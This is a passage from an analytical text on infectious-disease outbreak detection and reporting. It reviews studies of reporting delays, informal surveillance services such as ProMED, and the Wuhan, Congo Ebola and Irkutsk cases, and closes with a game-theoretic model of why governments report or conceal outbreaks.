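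Kluberg and colleagues compared outbreaks before and after the Regulations took effect on 15 June 2007 and found a *hazard ratio* for discovery of 1.84 (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 2.35). This means that after that date, an undiscovered outbreak was 1.84 times as likely to be discovered on any given day. They mistakenly describe this as an 84% reduction in delay. If the daily chance of discovery stays the same throughout an outbreak, a ratio of 1.84 divides the typical delay by 1.84, so 24 days become 13, a reduction of about 46%.

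The hazard ratio for public reporting was 1.18 (interval 0.93 to 1.49), so the data are compatible with no change. Discovery sped up without publication speeding up much, which is roughly what one would expect when rules restrict what the WHO may publish.

The Regulations may not explain the faster discovery either. When Kluberg and colleagues moved the line dividing the earlier and later periods to June of other years, the improvement was greatest at June 2005, with a ratio of 2.01. States had adopted the new text only a month earlier, and it would not bind them for another two years. Governments may have begun preparing as soon as they agreed the text, or while they were negotiating it. The confidence intervals for 2005 and 2007 also overlap a good deal, so the peak year is uncertain. But SARS and the spread of the internet to new places came in the same years, and a before-and-after comparison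 cannot separate their effects from the treaty's. Most likely, discovery was getting faster throughout the period for several reasons, and the Regulations helped by an amount nobody has measured.

It is unclear whether earlier detection has saved lives. Timothy Brewer, who worked on both Chan's study and Mondor's, told The Hospitalist (*Outbreak detection gets faster*) that the median time to discovery had fallen from 30 days in 1996 to 14 in 2008. He added that faster detection intuitively seems better, but "we lack evidence to prove that". A warning helps only if somebody can act on it, and much of the world lacks enough laboratories and nurses to do so.

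### False alarms and outbreaks nobody admitted

Chan, Mondor, Tsai and Kluberg all drew their outbreaks from the WHO's Disease Outbreak News, and Bahk and colleagues drew theirs from official websites. All five studies therefore include only events that some official body eventually acknowledged. They leave out rumours that proved false, which makes the informal services look more reliable than they are. They also leave out outbreaks that governments successfully denied and so never reported, which makes governments look faster to report than they are. These biases favour opposite sides, and nobody knows how large either is.

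The WHO's public record is also a narrow sample. Weets, Carlson and colleagues, in a study prepared for *BMJ Global Health*, counted 242 of these notices from 2020 to 2023, or about five a month. This matches Hamblion's figure and is one in seven of the new events the WHO identifies. Chan and Kluberg narrowed the sample further by excluding single cases, laboratory accidents and acts of bioterrorism. The studies therefore don't show how quickly outsiders would detect a laboratory escape, the kind of outbreak whose owner has most to hide.

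Open-source services also miss outbreaks. HealthMap's official feed held 170 new outbreak reports in the second half of 2012, and Bahk and colleagues found no match among the informal sources for 59 of them (34.7%). The search, which was by disease and country, may have missed some matches. But if the unmatched reports are counted, informal sources were first for about 46% of the outbreaks that officials reported, rather than 70%. Mondor and colleagues found that governments were first for 61% of the outbreaks in their study. Earlier work had credited informal sources with 65% of the outbreaks that the WHO learned of, but Mondor and colleagues looked for that proportion and did not find it.

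None of these studies gives a false-alarm rate for ProMED or HealthMap. The closest is *Early Detection of Public Health Emergencies of International Concern through Undiagnosed Disease Reports*, in which Rolland, Lazarus and colleagues (2020) at France's health ministry followed up all 371 undiagnosed human illnesses that ProMED posted between January 2007 and June 2018. They could find a final diagnosis for 127 (34%), and the WHO published a notice on only 24 (6.5%).

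The other 93.5% were not necessarily false alarms. Most came from poor countries, where a cluster of deaths may go undiagnosed because the nearest laboratory is a day's drive away, and where the cause is often a common disease. The WHO also declines to publish on many real outbreaks. Still, a reader could conclude little from a ProMED post of this kind on the day it appeared, since about two in three of the outbreaks were never diagnosed.

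Some of the 24 events were reported early enough to justify the work of reading all the other reports. In February 2015 ProMED carried a report of an unexplained illness in Brazil that proved to be Zika, 254 days before the WHO's outbreak notice. Reports of people in China falling ill from powdered milk preceded the WHO's notice by 28 days. Rolland and colleagues give a median lead of 18.5 days, but their list yields that figure only without the four events on which the WHO published first. The median for all 24 is nine days.

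The WHO's own log gives another partial measure. In the Americas, 44% of its events proved not to be outbreaks or carried no international risk. These events had already passed the first filters, so the proportion among raw signals must be higher. Such alarms were still arriving on 5 October 2026, when ProMED's home page listed a post in Russian about a fatal pneumonia in the Irkutsk region and the refutation of suspected plague. The next chapter discusses this case.

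### Where the services get their news

Informal sources are not always independent. A ProMED post may only relay a ministry's statement, but Bahk and colleagues counted such a post as informal because HealthMap had collected it through an informal feed. Several services can also carry the same newspaper story, as with the nurse's illness, so a reader who sees it on three services still has only one source.

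ProMED and similar services get most of their news from the press. Of the 371 undiagnosed illnesses in Rolland's study, 67% reached ProMED through national press, 25% through international media and 8% through experts. The services therefore depend heavily on whether local journalists are allowed to write about an outbreak, which the hazard owner can often influence.

Tsai and colleagues found that ProMED's lead over the WHO was longest in countries with the most civil liberties. The odds of a gap of more than three days were about ten times as high in countries that the American organisation Freedom House rated as free as in those it rated as not free, though the interval around this estimate is very wide (1.7 to 65). They had predicted this result because a free press publishes long before the ministry and the WHO have finished their procedures, so the longer gap need not mean that free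 governments report more slowly. Where the press is not free, ProMED has nothing to publish until the government speaks, and the two reports come out together. A short gap can therefore mean either that officials were prompt or that everybody was kept waiting, and Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that a narrowing gap in such countries "might be meaningless" for public health.

Open-source detection adds most where a government would probably have reported the outbreak anyway, a week later. In a closed country, it depends on someone taking a risk to share information. This is the main limit on its use as a check on hazard owners who hide outbreaks.

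On its page for submitting reports, ProMED says it accepts first-hand accounts, lets senders remain anonymous and is unaffected by censorship. It can protect a source's name better than the WHO promises to, because the WHO owes its member states an account of where its information came from and ProMED does not. Some of its moderators, however, have government ties. Its team page lists a department head at a national medical research centre in Russia as a leading moderator of the Russian-language network, and a former director in Cambodia's health ministry as a leading moderator of the Mekong network. Both bring useful knowledge and contacts, and there is no evidence that either has held anything back. But a moderator employed by a state may face pressure over an outbreak there that a moderator in Boston would not.

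### Who pays, and who can stop the alerts

GPHIN's problems arose within the Canadian government, not from another country hiding an outbreak. The *Globe and Mail*, a Canadian newspaper, reported in July 2020 that managers at the Public Health Agency had begun to require senior approval before analysts could issue an alert, and that the alerts had stopped in May 2019, seven months before the first news from Wuhan. Analysts continued to read the news and send summaries to officials inside Canada. The government appointed an independent panel to review the network, and in 2021 the panel recommended clearer procedures for issuing alerts.

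Of the first chapter's four questions about independence, GPHIN did well on who held the instrument and who saw the raw data, because foreign governments controlled neither. It failed on who may publish, because Canadian managers had to approve its alerts. Although they had no outbreak of their own to conceal, they had other priorities and little to gain from alerting foreign subscribers.

No government controls ProMED, and none is obliged to fund it. In July 2023 ISID's *Important Updates to ProMED* (2023) described the service as in "dire financial straits". A campaign to raise $1 million, begun in October 2022, had brought in $20,000. The pandemic had released a lot of money for disease surveillance, but ISID's traditional funders had moved to project grants, assuming that governments and international bodies would cover the running costs. Meanwhile, several governments and companies were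 copying ProMED's posts and redistributing them without paying.

ISID responded by restricting access to ProMED. It had already shut off ProMED's Twitter account and RSS feed, the channel that lets other software collect new posts automatically. In July it limited searches to the previous month's posts and announced that every reader would soon need a login, and that how far back readers could search would depend on their paid plan. Some of the ProMED team protested in a public letter. ISID's *Statement on the Future of ProMED*, the reply from its chief executive, conceded that payments to moderators would be up to two months late and that there would probably be fewer posts for a while. She wrote that ISID had carried the costs since 1999 and saw no other way to keep going.

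The complaint about copying is fair, but requiring subscriptions harms other users. Aggregators such as HealthMap took in ProMED's reports alongside the news, and researchers used the open archive to check how early the warnings had been. Clinics in poor countries, which are the most likely to see a new disease, are also the least likely to buy a subscription.

ProMED survived, and in 2026 it was still posting daily, behind a login and a subscription. ISID's *Invest in the Mission*, an undated appeal for donations, gives it 14,962 users and more than 8,400 moderated reports a year. It had 20,000 email subscribers in 2023, so its audience may have shrunk by a quarter, though ISID may not have counted users and subscribers in the same way. BEACON, a newer, free service at Boston University, uses artificial intelligence to find signals, which analysts in 13 countries verify before publication.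 It reported more than a thousand outbreaks in its first year, according to Boston 25 News' *‘Translates into lives saved’* (2026). Like ProMED, it will need continued funding to last.

EIOS has the strongest backing of these systems and the closest ties to governments. It belongs to the WHO's Hub for Pandemic and Epidemic Intelligence, which Germany helped to found in 2021, and it monitors the same member states that use it. This does not necessarily corrupt the results, because the material is public and a government cannot remove a foreign newspaper from the feed. But a ministry that sees the same signals as the WHO can prepare its answer before the WHO asks about them.

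In October 2026 the WHO announced a strategy for the Hub under which every country should, by 2030, be able to detect and understand a new health threat within 24 hours of its appearance. This target is very ambitious, since the median time to discovery between 1996 and 2014 was 20 days. It addresses discovery, which was already getting faster, and sets no deadline for telling anyone else about the threat.

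## How events in Wuhan, Congo and Irkutsk reached the WHO

The WHO learned of the first COVID-19 cases from a website and of a suspected plague death in Siberia from the press. It learned of an Ebola epidemic in Congo from an alert, but did not name the sender in its public notices. The published record does not show a government notification arriving first in any of these events.

### Wuhan, December 2019 to January 2020

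The first known patients fell ill in the first half of December 2019. By the last week of the month, several hospitals in Wuhan were treating patients for a pneumonia that doctors could not identify, and some doctors sent lung fluid samples to commercial laboratories. On 30 December one laboratory sent Wuhan Central Hospital a result that pointed to the SARS coronavirus, a close relative of the real cause. Ai Fen, the head of the emergency department, circled the word "SARS" and sent a picture of the report to a former classmate. The picture reached Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at the same hospital, who warned a chat group of fellow graduates. Police reprimanded him on 3 January for spreading rumours.

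Also on 30 December, the city's health commission sent hospitals two urgent notices, asking them to report cases of unexplained pneumonia and forbidding anyone to release information about treatment without permission. The notices mentioned the Huanan seafood market. Copies were online within hours. A Chinese business newspaper called the commission's public hotline, and staff confirmed that the notices were genuine.

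ProMED published a machine translation of the resulting story, with a request for more information. The post is dated 11:59 p.m. on 30 December, US Eastern Time, when it was already 31 December in Wuhan. According to AKIpress' *Outbreak of pneumonia in children reported in China*, citing the *Telegraph*, the post alerted many doctors and scientists, including senior WHO officials, to the disease.

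The commission published its own statement later on the 31st. As *Pneumonia outbreak in Wuhan city, China* (2020), from Ireland's health surveillance agency, HPSC, summarises it, there were 27 cases, seven severe, all linked to the market, and the Chinese authorities had documented no spread between people. ProMED therefore preceded the official public statement by hours at most. The leak probably hastened the statement, though only the commission could confirm that.

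In its first public notice, the WHO (2020) wrote that its China office "was informed" of the cases on 31 December, which sounds like a self-report. But according to the WHO's later timeline, staff in the China office found the statement on the commission's website and sent a translation to the regional office, while the WHO's own scanning system, EIOS, picked up the ProMED post. China had told its own public about the cases but had not notified the WHO.

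ProMED issued its alert from outside the system, but its moderators had no patients or samples. Everything they published came from the commission's documents and the staff who answered its telephone. The leak changed the answer to only one of the first chapter's four questions about independence, the question of who may publish.

Other outsiders could see the same material but could not learn much more from it. Taiwan's disease control agency wrote to the WHO on 31 December, citing news reports of at least seven cases and adding that the patients were in isolation. Taiwan later argued that the isolation should have signalled spread between people. But hospitals isolate patients with an unknown pneumonia as a precaution, so it was weak evidence either way.

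On 1 January the WHO asked China for more information. By 3 January the national authorities had reported 44 patients, 11 of them severely ill, with no cause identified. The reply took about two days, twice as long as the International Health Regulations (IHR) allow. The WHO passed the information to governments and the public on 5 January.

By then outsiders knew there was a cluster, where it was, and roughly how large the authorities believed it to be. They did not know what caused it or how it spread, and had to get both answers from China.

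On 9 January China's official press agency announced that a new coronavirus was the cause of the outbreak. According to HPSC, it had been confirmed in 15 of the 59 patients then known. Two days later Edward Holmes, a virologist in Sydney, posted the virus's genome on an open website on behalf of Zhang Yongzhen, whose laboratory in Shanghai had decoded it. The Chinese authorities released sequences the next day. The Associated Press reported in June 2020 that government laboratories had decoded the genome more than a week before its release.

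Outsiders need the hazard owner to share a genome only once, because laboratories anywhere can then design tests from the sequence without patient samples. The WHO published a test protocol from a Berlin laboratory on 13 January, and on the same day Thailand confirmed the first known case outside China.

How the virus spread was harder to learn from a distance, because the evidence was in lists of who had met whom. On 14 January the WHO relayed China's preliminary finding of "no clear evidence" that people were infecting each other. The same day, a WHO official told reporters that limited spread between people, mainly within families, was possible. On 20 January, three weeks after the leak, Zhong Nanshan, who led a team of experts for the national government, said on state television that the virus did pass between people and that one patient had infected 14 health workers. The authorities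 closed off Wuhan on 23 January.

In the *New England Journal of Medicine* on 29 January, Chinese researchers analysed the case files of the first 425 confirmed patients and concluded that people had been infecting close contacts since the middle of December. The leaked notices did not contain enough information to support that conclusion.

On 17 January epidemiologists at Imperial College London estimated the size of the outbreak without the missing lists, using three infected travellers, two detected in Thailand and one in Japan. About 3,300 people a day flew abroad from Wuhan's airport, which served some 19 million people. The researchers assumed about ten days between infection and detection, during which about 33,000 people would have flown abroad. The chance of an infected person being detected abroad was therefore 33,000 in 19 million, or about one in 576. Three such travellers implied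 roughly 1,700 cases in Wuhan, where the official count was 41.

The estimate ranged from about 400 to 4,500, but even the low end was ten times the official figure, and a single market could hardly account for so many people. The method is limited as a warning because it works only after the disease has reached other countries.

In its 2021 report, the Independent Panel praised Wuhan's clinicians for spotting the cluster quickly but judged the formal procedures much too slow. It also argued that the WHO could have told countries to assume, as a precaution, that the virus passed between people. That would have been reasonable, because if the assumption proved wrong, hospitals would have wasted some masks and isolation beds for a few weeks, and the opposite mistake was far more harmful.

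The same route worked much faster in November 2023, when ProMED relayed a Taiwanese broadcaster's report that sick children were overwhelming hospitals in Beijing and Liaoning. The WHO asked China for details, and China, which had nothing embarrassing to disclose, replied within about a day that known infections were causing the illnesses.

### Congo, 2026

Bundibugyo virus is related to the Zaire strain of Ebola virus, which caused most of Congo's earlier outbreaks. Bundibugyo had caused only two known outbreaks, in 2007 and 2012, and killed between 30% and 50% of patients. It has no licensed vaccine.

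The first patient known to the authorities was a health worker in Bunia, the capital of Ituri province in north-eastern Congo, who fell ill on 24 April 2026. PBS dates the illness and death to 24–27 April and reports that the body was then taken to the mining town of Mongbwalu. Congo's health minister, Samuel Roger Kamba, said that mourners touched the body at the funeral, believing that a mystical illness had caused the death. Mongbwalu's former mayor estimated that 60 to 80 people had died in the town before the authorities raised the alarm, with six to eight deaths a day at one stage. The Telegraph India's *Faulty tests, funeral rituals fuel Ebola spread in Congo*, which draws on Reuters, reports both Kamba's and the former mayor's accounts.

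On 5 May the WHO received an alert about an unknown illness in the Mongbwalu area that had killed four health workers within four days. The sender could have been the health ministry, a clinic or an aid organisation, so it is unclear whether the alert counts as a self-report. Anne Ancia, the WHO's representative in Congo, reached Ituri on 12 May. Ancia (2026) writes in *Update on the outbreak of Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* that she and her colleagues worked with provincial authorities on the investigations that led to a diagnosis.

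Field teams investigated on 13 May, and the next day the national biomedical institute in Kinshasa analysed 13 blood samples. Eight contained Bundibugyo virus, according to the WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). On 15 May Congo's health ministry declared an outbreak, and Uganda confirmed the disease in a Congolese man who had died in Kampala. The WHO's director-general declared an international emergency on 16 May.

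Ten days passed between the alert and the declaration, but the virus had been spreading for much longer. Internal WHO documents seen by Reuters refer to a "four-week detection gap" between the first known symptoms and laboratory confirmation. That figure does not match the health worker's case, in which symptoms began 20 days before the Kinshasa result. *The 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak*, a review in a medical journal, places several weeks of undetected spread between weeks 15 and 19 of the year, which would mean from early April.

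In August the WHO moved the outbreak's start back further. Omnicuris (2026), a medical education site, reports that genetic sequencing dated the first transmission to February and that doctors had mistaken early cases for malaria and typhoid. Because viruses accumulate mutations at a roughly steady rate, researchers can compare genomes from different patients to estimate when the viruses last shared an ancestor, usually with a margin of weeks. Even so, a February start means that the virus circulated for two to three months before anybody alerted the WHO, compared with a median discovery delay of 20 days in the study by Kluberg and colleagues.

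Ebola has been discovered late before. Officials declared the West African epidemic in March 2014, though the first case dated from December 2013 (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026).

Much of the delay came from the laboratory in Bunia. Its test cartridges were designed for the Zaire strain and gave negative results. These ruled out only that strain, but local staff reportedly set the samples aside instead of sending them on for broader testing. Jean-Jacques Muyembe, who directs the institute in Kinshasa, said the samples that arrived later were too small and had been transported at the wrong temperature. The institute's test for the whole family of viruses that includes Ebola came back positive.

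The illness was also easy to mistake for malaria, which is common in the region and can cause the same fever, headache, vomiting and diarrhoea, as Gale, Kavanagh and Kew note in *Rare Ebola's silent spread in Congo exposes gaps in surveillance system*. Armed conflict kept investigators out of some areas. According to the WHO, Congo had recorded 44 attacks on health facilities and 742 incidents affecting aid workers since January 2025.

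Some commentators blame cuts in foreign aid. *The cost of blind spots*, a journal article, argues that closing the American aid agency USAID in 2025 made outbreaks harder to detect. Think Global Health (2026) says American and international bodies probably lacked resources for disease surveillance, but concedes that the early response was prompt. The cuts may well have slowed detection, but they cannot be the whole explanation. Congo declared another Ebola outbreak in September 2025, after USAID had closed, and ended it within three months at 64 cases (allAfrica, *What Is the Bundibugyo Virus Disease?*, 2026). That outbreak was of the Zaire strain, which the usual test detects.

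There is little sign that the national government was reluctant to report, as it declared the outbreak on the day it was confirmed. In the WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease Caused By Bundibugyo Virus* (2026), the director-general thanked Congo and Uganda for their "frankness", but this is weaker evidence because the WHO needs both governments' cooperation and would probably have thanked them anyway.

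Local reporting appears to have worked less well. If the former mayor is right, officials in Mongbwalu were counting several deaths a day before anyone outside the area heard. The deaths of four health workers from an unknown illness within four days would meet the IHR's criteria for severity and unusualness without any laboratory result. No published account shows that anyone hid the deaths. It seems more likely that people who had some of the information did not recognise its significance or did not pass it on. Better test cartridges would have fixed some of this, but whether staff send on samples from an unexplained cluster after a negative test depends on training and habit.

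Outsiders had some signals of their own. Bhadelia, Gikandi and Lassmann (2026) published a timeline of events resembling viral haemorrhagic fever that BEACON had posted before the declaration. Such reports could have justified a closer look at the region, but they could not show which virus was responsible. Ugandan laboratories also independently found the virus in people who had travelled from Congo. If Congo had kept quiet, the Kampala patients might still have exposed the epidemic in mid-May, provided that Ugandan doctors thought to test for the right strain.

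Most of the information needed for an epidemic response had to come from Congo. In its August recommendations, the WHO asked the government to keep a list of all suspected, probable and confirmed cases, and to follow every contact of a confirmed or probable case daily for 21 days. It also asked the government to investigate every alert within 24 hours and report new cases daily. Satellites and news-scanning systems cannot produce these records, which depend on people who can visit a household and return the next day.

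By August, between 60% and 70% of new cases in Congo were people whom health workers had not been monitoring as contacts, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Of the 512 deaths reported between 21 October and 3 November, 335 happened outside treatment centres, according to the WHO. By 17 November the WHO counted more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths in eight of the country's provinces.

Congo's government was also partly a hazard owner in name only. One early case was in Goma, which Rwanda-backed M23 rebels controlled, but the IHR still required the government to report what happened there.

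### Irkutsk, October 2026

The Irkutsk Antiplague Research Institute, in southern Siberia, studies the bacterium that causes plague. On 29 September 2026 one of its laboratory workers entered hospital in the nearby town of Shelekhov with severe pneumonia. She died on 2 October. Media reports that day suggested that she had caught pneumonic plague at work. Pneumonic plague infects the lungs and can pass from person to person.

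The WHO learned of the death from these reports on the same day, according to its *Pneumonia of undetermined etiology* (2026). Russia had not notified the WHO, according to *Did Russia play by the rules in reporting lab worker's death?*, an NPR story carried by KJZZ. On Saturday 3 October the WHO sent Russia a verification request. On Tuesday 6 October a WHO spokesman made the main reply public by reading it out. It said there was no case of plague in Irkutsk.

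Accounts disagree about when the reply arrived. ABC News' *WHO officials say unclear how Russia plague lab worker died* (2026) gives Monday, while *WHO Asks Russia For More Information About Death Of Plague Unit Employee* (Cullinan, 2026) gives Wednesday. An earlier message may explain part of the confusion. *Russia tells WHO there are no plague cases in Siberian city*, a Reuters report in The Korea Times, mentions that Moscow had previously told the WHO it was investigating whether plague caused the death.

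If that message reached Geneva by Sunday, Russia may have met the 24-hour deadline for an initial reply. Whichever reported date is correct, the substantive answer took at least two days. The News International's *WHO confirms death at Russian research lab, says no plague case registered* (2026) reports that the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said Russia had informed the WHO by standard procedure. Russia's answer to the WHO's question could fit that description, but by the WHO's account, Russia had not notified it before it asked.

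Whether Russia had to notify depends on the IHR's four questions. On the published facts, a defence that it had no confirmed case of plague would look weak. Unexplained fatal pneumonia in an employee of a plague institute is unusual, and officials could foresee that other countries might restrict travel, so the answer to two of the questions is "yes". Russia was also treating plague as a possibility, since it quarantined about 200 contacts.

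The first reply left out much of what the WHO needed. Reuters could not tell from it whether laboratories had tested the dead woman as well as her contacts. At a briefing on 7 October the WHO's director-general said he could not make a full risk assessment. Maria Van Kerkhove, who directs the WHO's epidemic work, answered a question about a possible laboratory accident with "I know what you know from the media." The WHO asked which tests Russia had done, how the contacts were, and whether a second employee had pneumonia. It also wanted to know what the woman had been working on and what protective equipment she had used.

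By 10 October Russia had supplied some of the missing information. Its focal point told the WHO that laboratories had tested the woman and all her contacts and found none of the dangerous pathogens they looked for. None of the contacts fell ill, and no other case of severe pneumonia was linked to hers. Russia also denied that there had been an accident at the institute. Later that month Fakti's *Pneumonia death in Russia exposes weaknesses in health regulations*, citing Politico, reported that medical observation of the contacts had ended. The cause of the pneumonia remained unknown, and the WHO still wanted clinical and laboratory data.

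Local news organisations had independently reported the death, quarantines and restrictions at several hospitals, and one described agents of the FSB, the security service, escorting ambulances that carried her contacts. Young (2026), in *Russia says lab worker didn't die of plague*, searched scientific records and found that a person at the institute with the same surname and first initial as the woman named in local reports had co-authored work on the plague bacterium that year. This makes exposure at work possible but does not show that it happened. Some media reports claimed that she had broken a test tube of the bacterium on 25 September. Du (2026), in *Russian anti-plague institute employee dies of pneumonia of unknown etiology*, repeats this unconfirmed claim.

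The evidence against plague is stronger than the evidence for it, but nearly all of it comes from Russia. The negative tests are weak evidence without details of which tests were done, on what samples, and whether the patient had already received antibiotics. The absence of further illness is stronger evidence because outsiders can partly check it. Reporters who had noticed hospital restrictions would probably have noticed new patients too. But this does not rule out plague, since a patient with pneumonic plague does not always infect others, and doctors can give contacts preventive antibiotics.

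Only Russia could settle the question, because it held the tissue and blood samples, the hospital notes and the institute's records of who had handled which cultures. The WHO offered technical help with plague and laboratory safety but could not demand any of this material.

### Speed and candour

| | Wuhan | Congo | Irkutsk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First known illness | First half of December 2019 | 24 April 2026 (sequencing suggests February) | 29 September 2026, when the patient entered hospital |
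| How the WHO heard | City's website and ProMED, 31 December | Alert from an unnamed sender, 5 May | Media reports, 2 October |
| Time to the first substantive official answer | About two days from the WHO's request | Ten days from the alert to confirmation | Two to four days from the WHO's request |
| What outsiders worked out | That a cluster existed; later, that it was far larger than the official count | That fevers of unknown cause were occurring; that infected travellers had reached Uganda | That a plague institute's worker had died and that hospitals had imposed restrictions |
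| What they needed from the owner | First genome, contact lists, infections among health workers | Samples, case lists, contact lists, access | Samples, list of tests, laboratory records |
| Still missing | Nothing on whether it spreads between people, after 20 January | Many contacts and chains of infection | Cause of death |

The WHO heard of the Irkutsk death within three days of the woman's admission to hospital, and of the Wuhan cluster about three weeks after the first known illnesses. In Congo the delay was two to three months, if the sequencing is right. Congo's government was the most forthcoming of the three once it had a result, and its longer delay had more to do with test cartridges and roads than with a lack of candour.

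The deadline for answering verification requests would not have revealed Congo's delay, because it starts only when the WHO has something to ask about. It did reveal the slow replies from China and Russia, where outsiders had heard of the events quickly. Reporters in both countries could still publish a rumour or telephone an official, and people in hospitals or health offices had passed on information. Mongbwalu, in Congo, had at least as many deaths, but fewer people there were in a position to recognise that the deaths were linked.

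Outsiders could eventually check China's account because the disease spread abroad. Foreign laboratories could test infected travellers and measure the outbreak without relying on Beijing. The Irkutsk case seems to have stopped at one death, so foreign laboratories have nothing to test.

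## Why a government reports an outbreak or hides it

Peru reported a cholera outbreak in 1991, as the rules then required, and its South American neighbours immediately banned its food. "Nothing compares to the loss of markets," its health minister said. Lost food sales and tourism cost the country $790 million, far more than illness and missed work did.

Malani and Laxminarayan (2007), in *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks*, cite Peru's losses to introduce a mathematical model of a government's choice to report or hide an outbreak. In the model, a government hides an outbreak when it would lose more than it would gain by reporting, so silence does not require malice or incompetence.

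### The reporting condition

The model is a game between a country, its trading partners and the World Health Organization (WHO), played in five steps:

1. The WHO offers to pay for some of the country's disease surveillance, and the country decides how much to add.
2. An outbreak may begin. The more the country and the WHO have spent on surveillance, the likelier the country is to find it.
3. A country that finds an outbreak decides whether to report it.
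4. If it reports, the WHO sends help to contain the outbreak, and trading partners restrict trade and travel at the same time.
5. The outbreak either dies out or grows into an epidemic, which may spread abroad.

The partners impose these restrictions to keep the disease out, not to punish anyone. The country loses the same amount of money either way, so *sanction* here means any cost that others impose after a report.

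Let *p*(0) be the chance of an epidemic if the country gets no help, and *p*(*c*) the chance if it gets help *c*. Let *y* be what an epidemic would cost the country, and *S* the cost of the sanction. A government that stays silent expects to lose *p*(0)*y*. A government that reports expects to lose *p*(*c*)*y*, which is smaller, but also pays *S*. It therefore reports if

*S* ≤ [*p*(0) − *p*(*c*)] × *y*.

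The right-hand side is the value of the help to the country. In an invented example, help cuts the chance of an epidemic from 0.5 to 0.2, and an epidemic would cost the country 1,000. The help is then worth 0.3 × 1,000 = 300. If partners would respond to a report with sanctions costing the country 400, the government stays silent.

Like the plant operator upstream, the government counts only its own losses. If the same epidemic would cost other countries a further 9,000, the help is worth 3,000 to the world as a whole, but the government still compares its own gain of 300 with the 400 it would lose by reporting.

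Trading partners would often be better off if they could promise a mild response in advance, because they would then hear about more outbreaks. But once a country reports an outbreak, each partner does best by protecting itself. Worsnop (2017), in *Provoking Barriers*, argues that states conceal outbreaks because others "cannot credibly commit to not impose excessive measures". The WHO has a similar problem in the model. It has no legal power to punish silence, and a threat to withhold help from a country that reported late would not be believable, since the WHO would want to stop the epidemic anyway.

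### Suspicion, better tests and rumours

Trading partners sometimes impose restrictions before a country reports an outbreak. Malani and Laxminarayan count Vietnam's 2005 ban on poultry from 16 countries among the restrictions that governments imposed before any outbreak. They also list a 20% fall in French poultry consumption before anyone had found bird flu in France, although that fall came from domestic consumers, not trading partners.

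If a silent country already bears a cost *R* from such restrictions, reporting costs it only the difference, and the condition becomes

*S* − *R* ≤ [*p*(0) − *p*(*c*)] × *y*.

The invented example now gives four cases, with help worth 300 in each:

| Situation | Sanction after a report (*S*) | Restrictions on suspicion (*R*) | Extra cost of reporting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partners act only on reports | 400 | 0 | 400 | Silence |
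| Partners already suspect the country | 400 | 150 | 250 | Report |
| The country gets a more reliable test | 500 | 50 | 450 | Silence |
| An outside rumour then points to an outbreak | 500 | 250 | 250 | Report |

These cases illustrate the three results in the published version of the model, *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2011). Restrictions based on fear of an undetected outbreak encourage reporting, because a country already under suspicion has less to lose by reporting.

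Better tests may not encourage reporting and can even discourage it. When partners know that a country's test is reliable, a positive report alarms them more, so they impose heavier sanctions. They are also more reassured when the country reports nothing, so they relax the restrictions they impose on suspicion alone. Both changes give the government more reason to hide an outbreak.

The table leaves out a way in which a more reliable test encourages reporting. A government with an unreliable test has to allow for the chance that its positive result is wrong, in which case it would suffer the sanction and have no outbreak for the WHO to help with. Suppose that the old test was right about six positives in ten and the new one is right about nine in ten. The expected value of help then rises by half, from 300 to 450, which is just enough to cover the extra cost of reporting. Malani and Laxminarayan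 accept that better tests could increase or decrease reporting overall. They also argue that health agencies paid too much attention to tests that miss few cases and too little to tests that raise few false alarms, since a government that honestly reports a false alarm suffers the sanction and gains nothing from the help.

Unlike test results, rumours can spread without the government choosing to release them. A credible rumour raises the restrictions on a silent country, which gives its government less reason to stay silent. In the model, services such as ProMED can therefore be useful even when they know less than the government does. The published result is only that informal surveillance is "less likely to discourage disclosure" than better tests are, not that it always helps.

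One reason for the caution is that a rumour also makes a report more believable, so partners respond to the report more harshly. If the rumour in the example had raised the sanction from 500 to 560, reporting would have cost 310 more than silence and the government would have kept quiet. Another reason is that the more partners trust rumours, the more an absence of rumours reassures them, and they are wrong to be reassured when a country's newspapers cannot write about an outbreak.

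In the 2007 draft, Malani and Laxminarayan also describe a way to make countries volunteer information. Suppose three countries have outbreak risks of 2%, 6% and 10%, and partners cannot tell them apart, so they treat each as having the average risk, 6%. The safest country would gain by asking the WHO to audit its surveillance, even though it could no longer hide a positive result, because partners would then ease their restrictions on it. The other two have an average risk of 8%, so partners tighten restrictions on them, and the 6% country now wants an audit as well. Once it has one, partners can tell that the remaining country is the riskiest.

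Such audits would be voluntary, so they would avoid the sovereignty objection that has kept the WHO from getting a right to inspect outbreak sites. They would work only if partners actually treated audited countries better.

*The Right Combination of Carrots and Sticks* (Laxminarayan and Malani, 2009), a summary for general readers, recommends more valuable medical help and perhaps payments to offset sanctions, but not limits on sanctions. Laxminarayan and Malani's own condition only partly supports this conclusion. In the model, limits on suspicion-based restrictions would discourage reporting, but a limit on the sanction that follows a report would encourage it. In the first row of the table, a cap of 300 would be enough to make the government report. The case against such a cap has to rest on the other function of sanctions, which is to keep the disease from spreading after a report. In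 the draft, partners who took more account of the damage their sanctions do would impose lighter ones, and expected deaths after a report would rise.

### Why a government might not look

A government decides how much to spend on surveillance before it knows whether there is an outbreak, and the value of finding one depends on what happens after it reports. In the second row of the table, help is worth 300 and reporting costs an extra 250, so finding an outbreak leaves the country only 50 better off. Suppose an outbreak occurs one year in ten, and new laboratories would raise the chance of detecting it from 40% to 90%. The laboratories would be worth 0.1 × 0.5 × 50 = 2.5 a year, or 15 if reporting carried no extra cost. A government that could buy them for 10 a year would therefore do so only without the extra cost of reporting.

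In the model, a country cannot treat an outbreak without outside help, so a government that would hide whatever it found has no reason to look. A real government would still want to know, in order to protect its own people, but it is plausible that one inclined to hide outbreaks would look less. This blurs the distinction between owners that will not report and owners that cannot. A health ministry with few laboratories may be unable to detect an outbreak this year because an earlier government saw no advantage in being able to. Malani and Laxminarayan point out that companies face the same choice about whether to look for product defects, and a later chapter applies the condition to AI developers.

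Outside money solves only part of this problem. According to the research institute One Health Trust (2011), subsidies that depend on reporting give countries a further reason to cut their own surveillance. Laxminarayan and Malani also warn that a country confident of containing outbreaks does less to prevent them, just as banks may lend more recklessly if they expect a bailout. They suggest scaling sanctions to the size of an outbreak at the time the country reports it, so that a government that reported ten cases would face lighter sanctions than one that waited until there were a thousand.

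### What happened when the price of reporting changed

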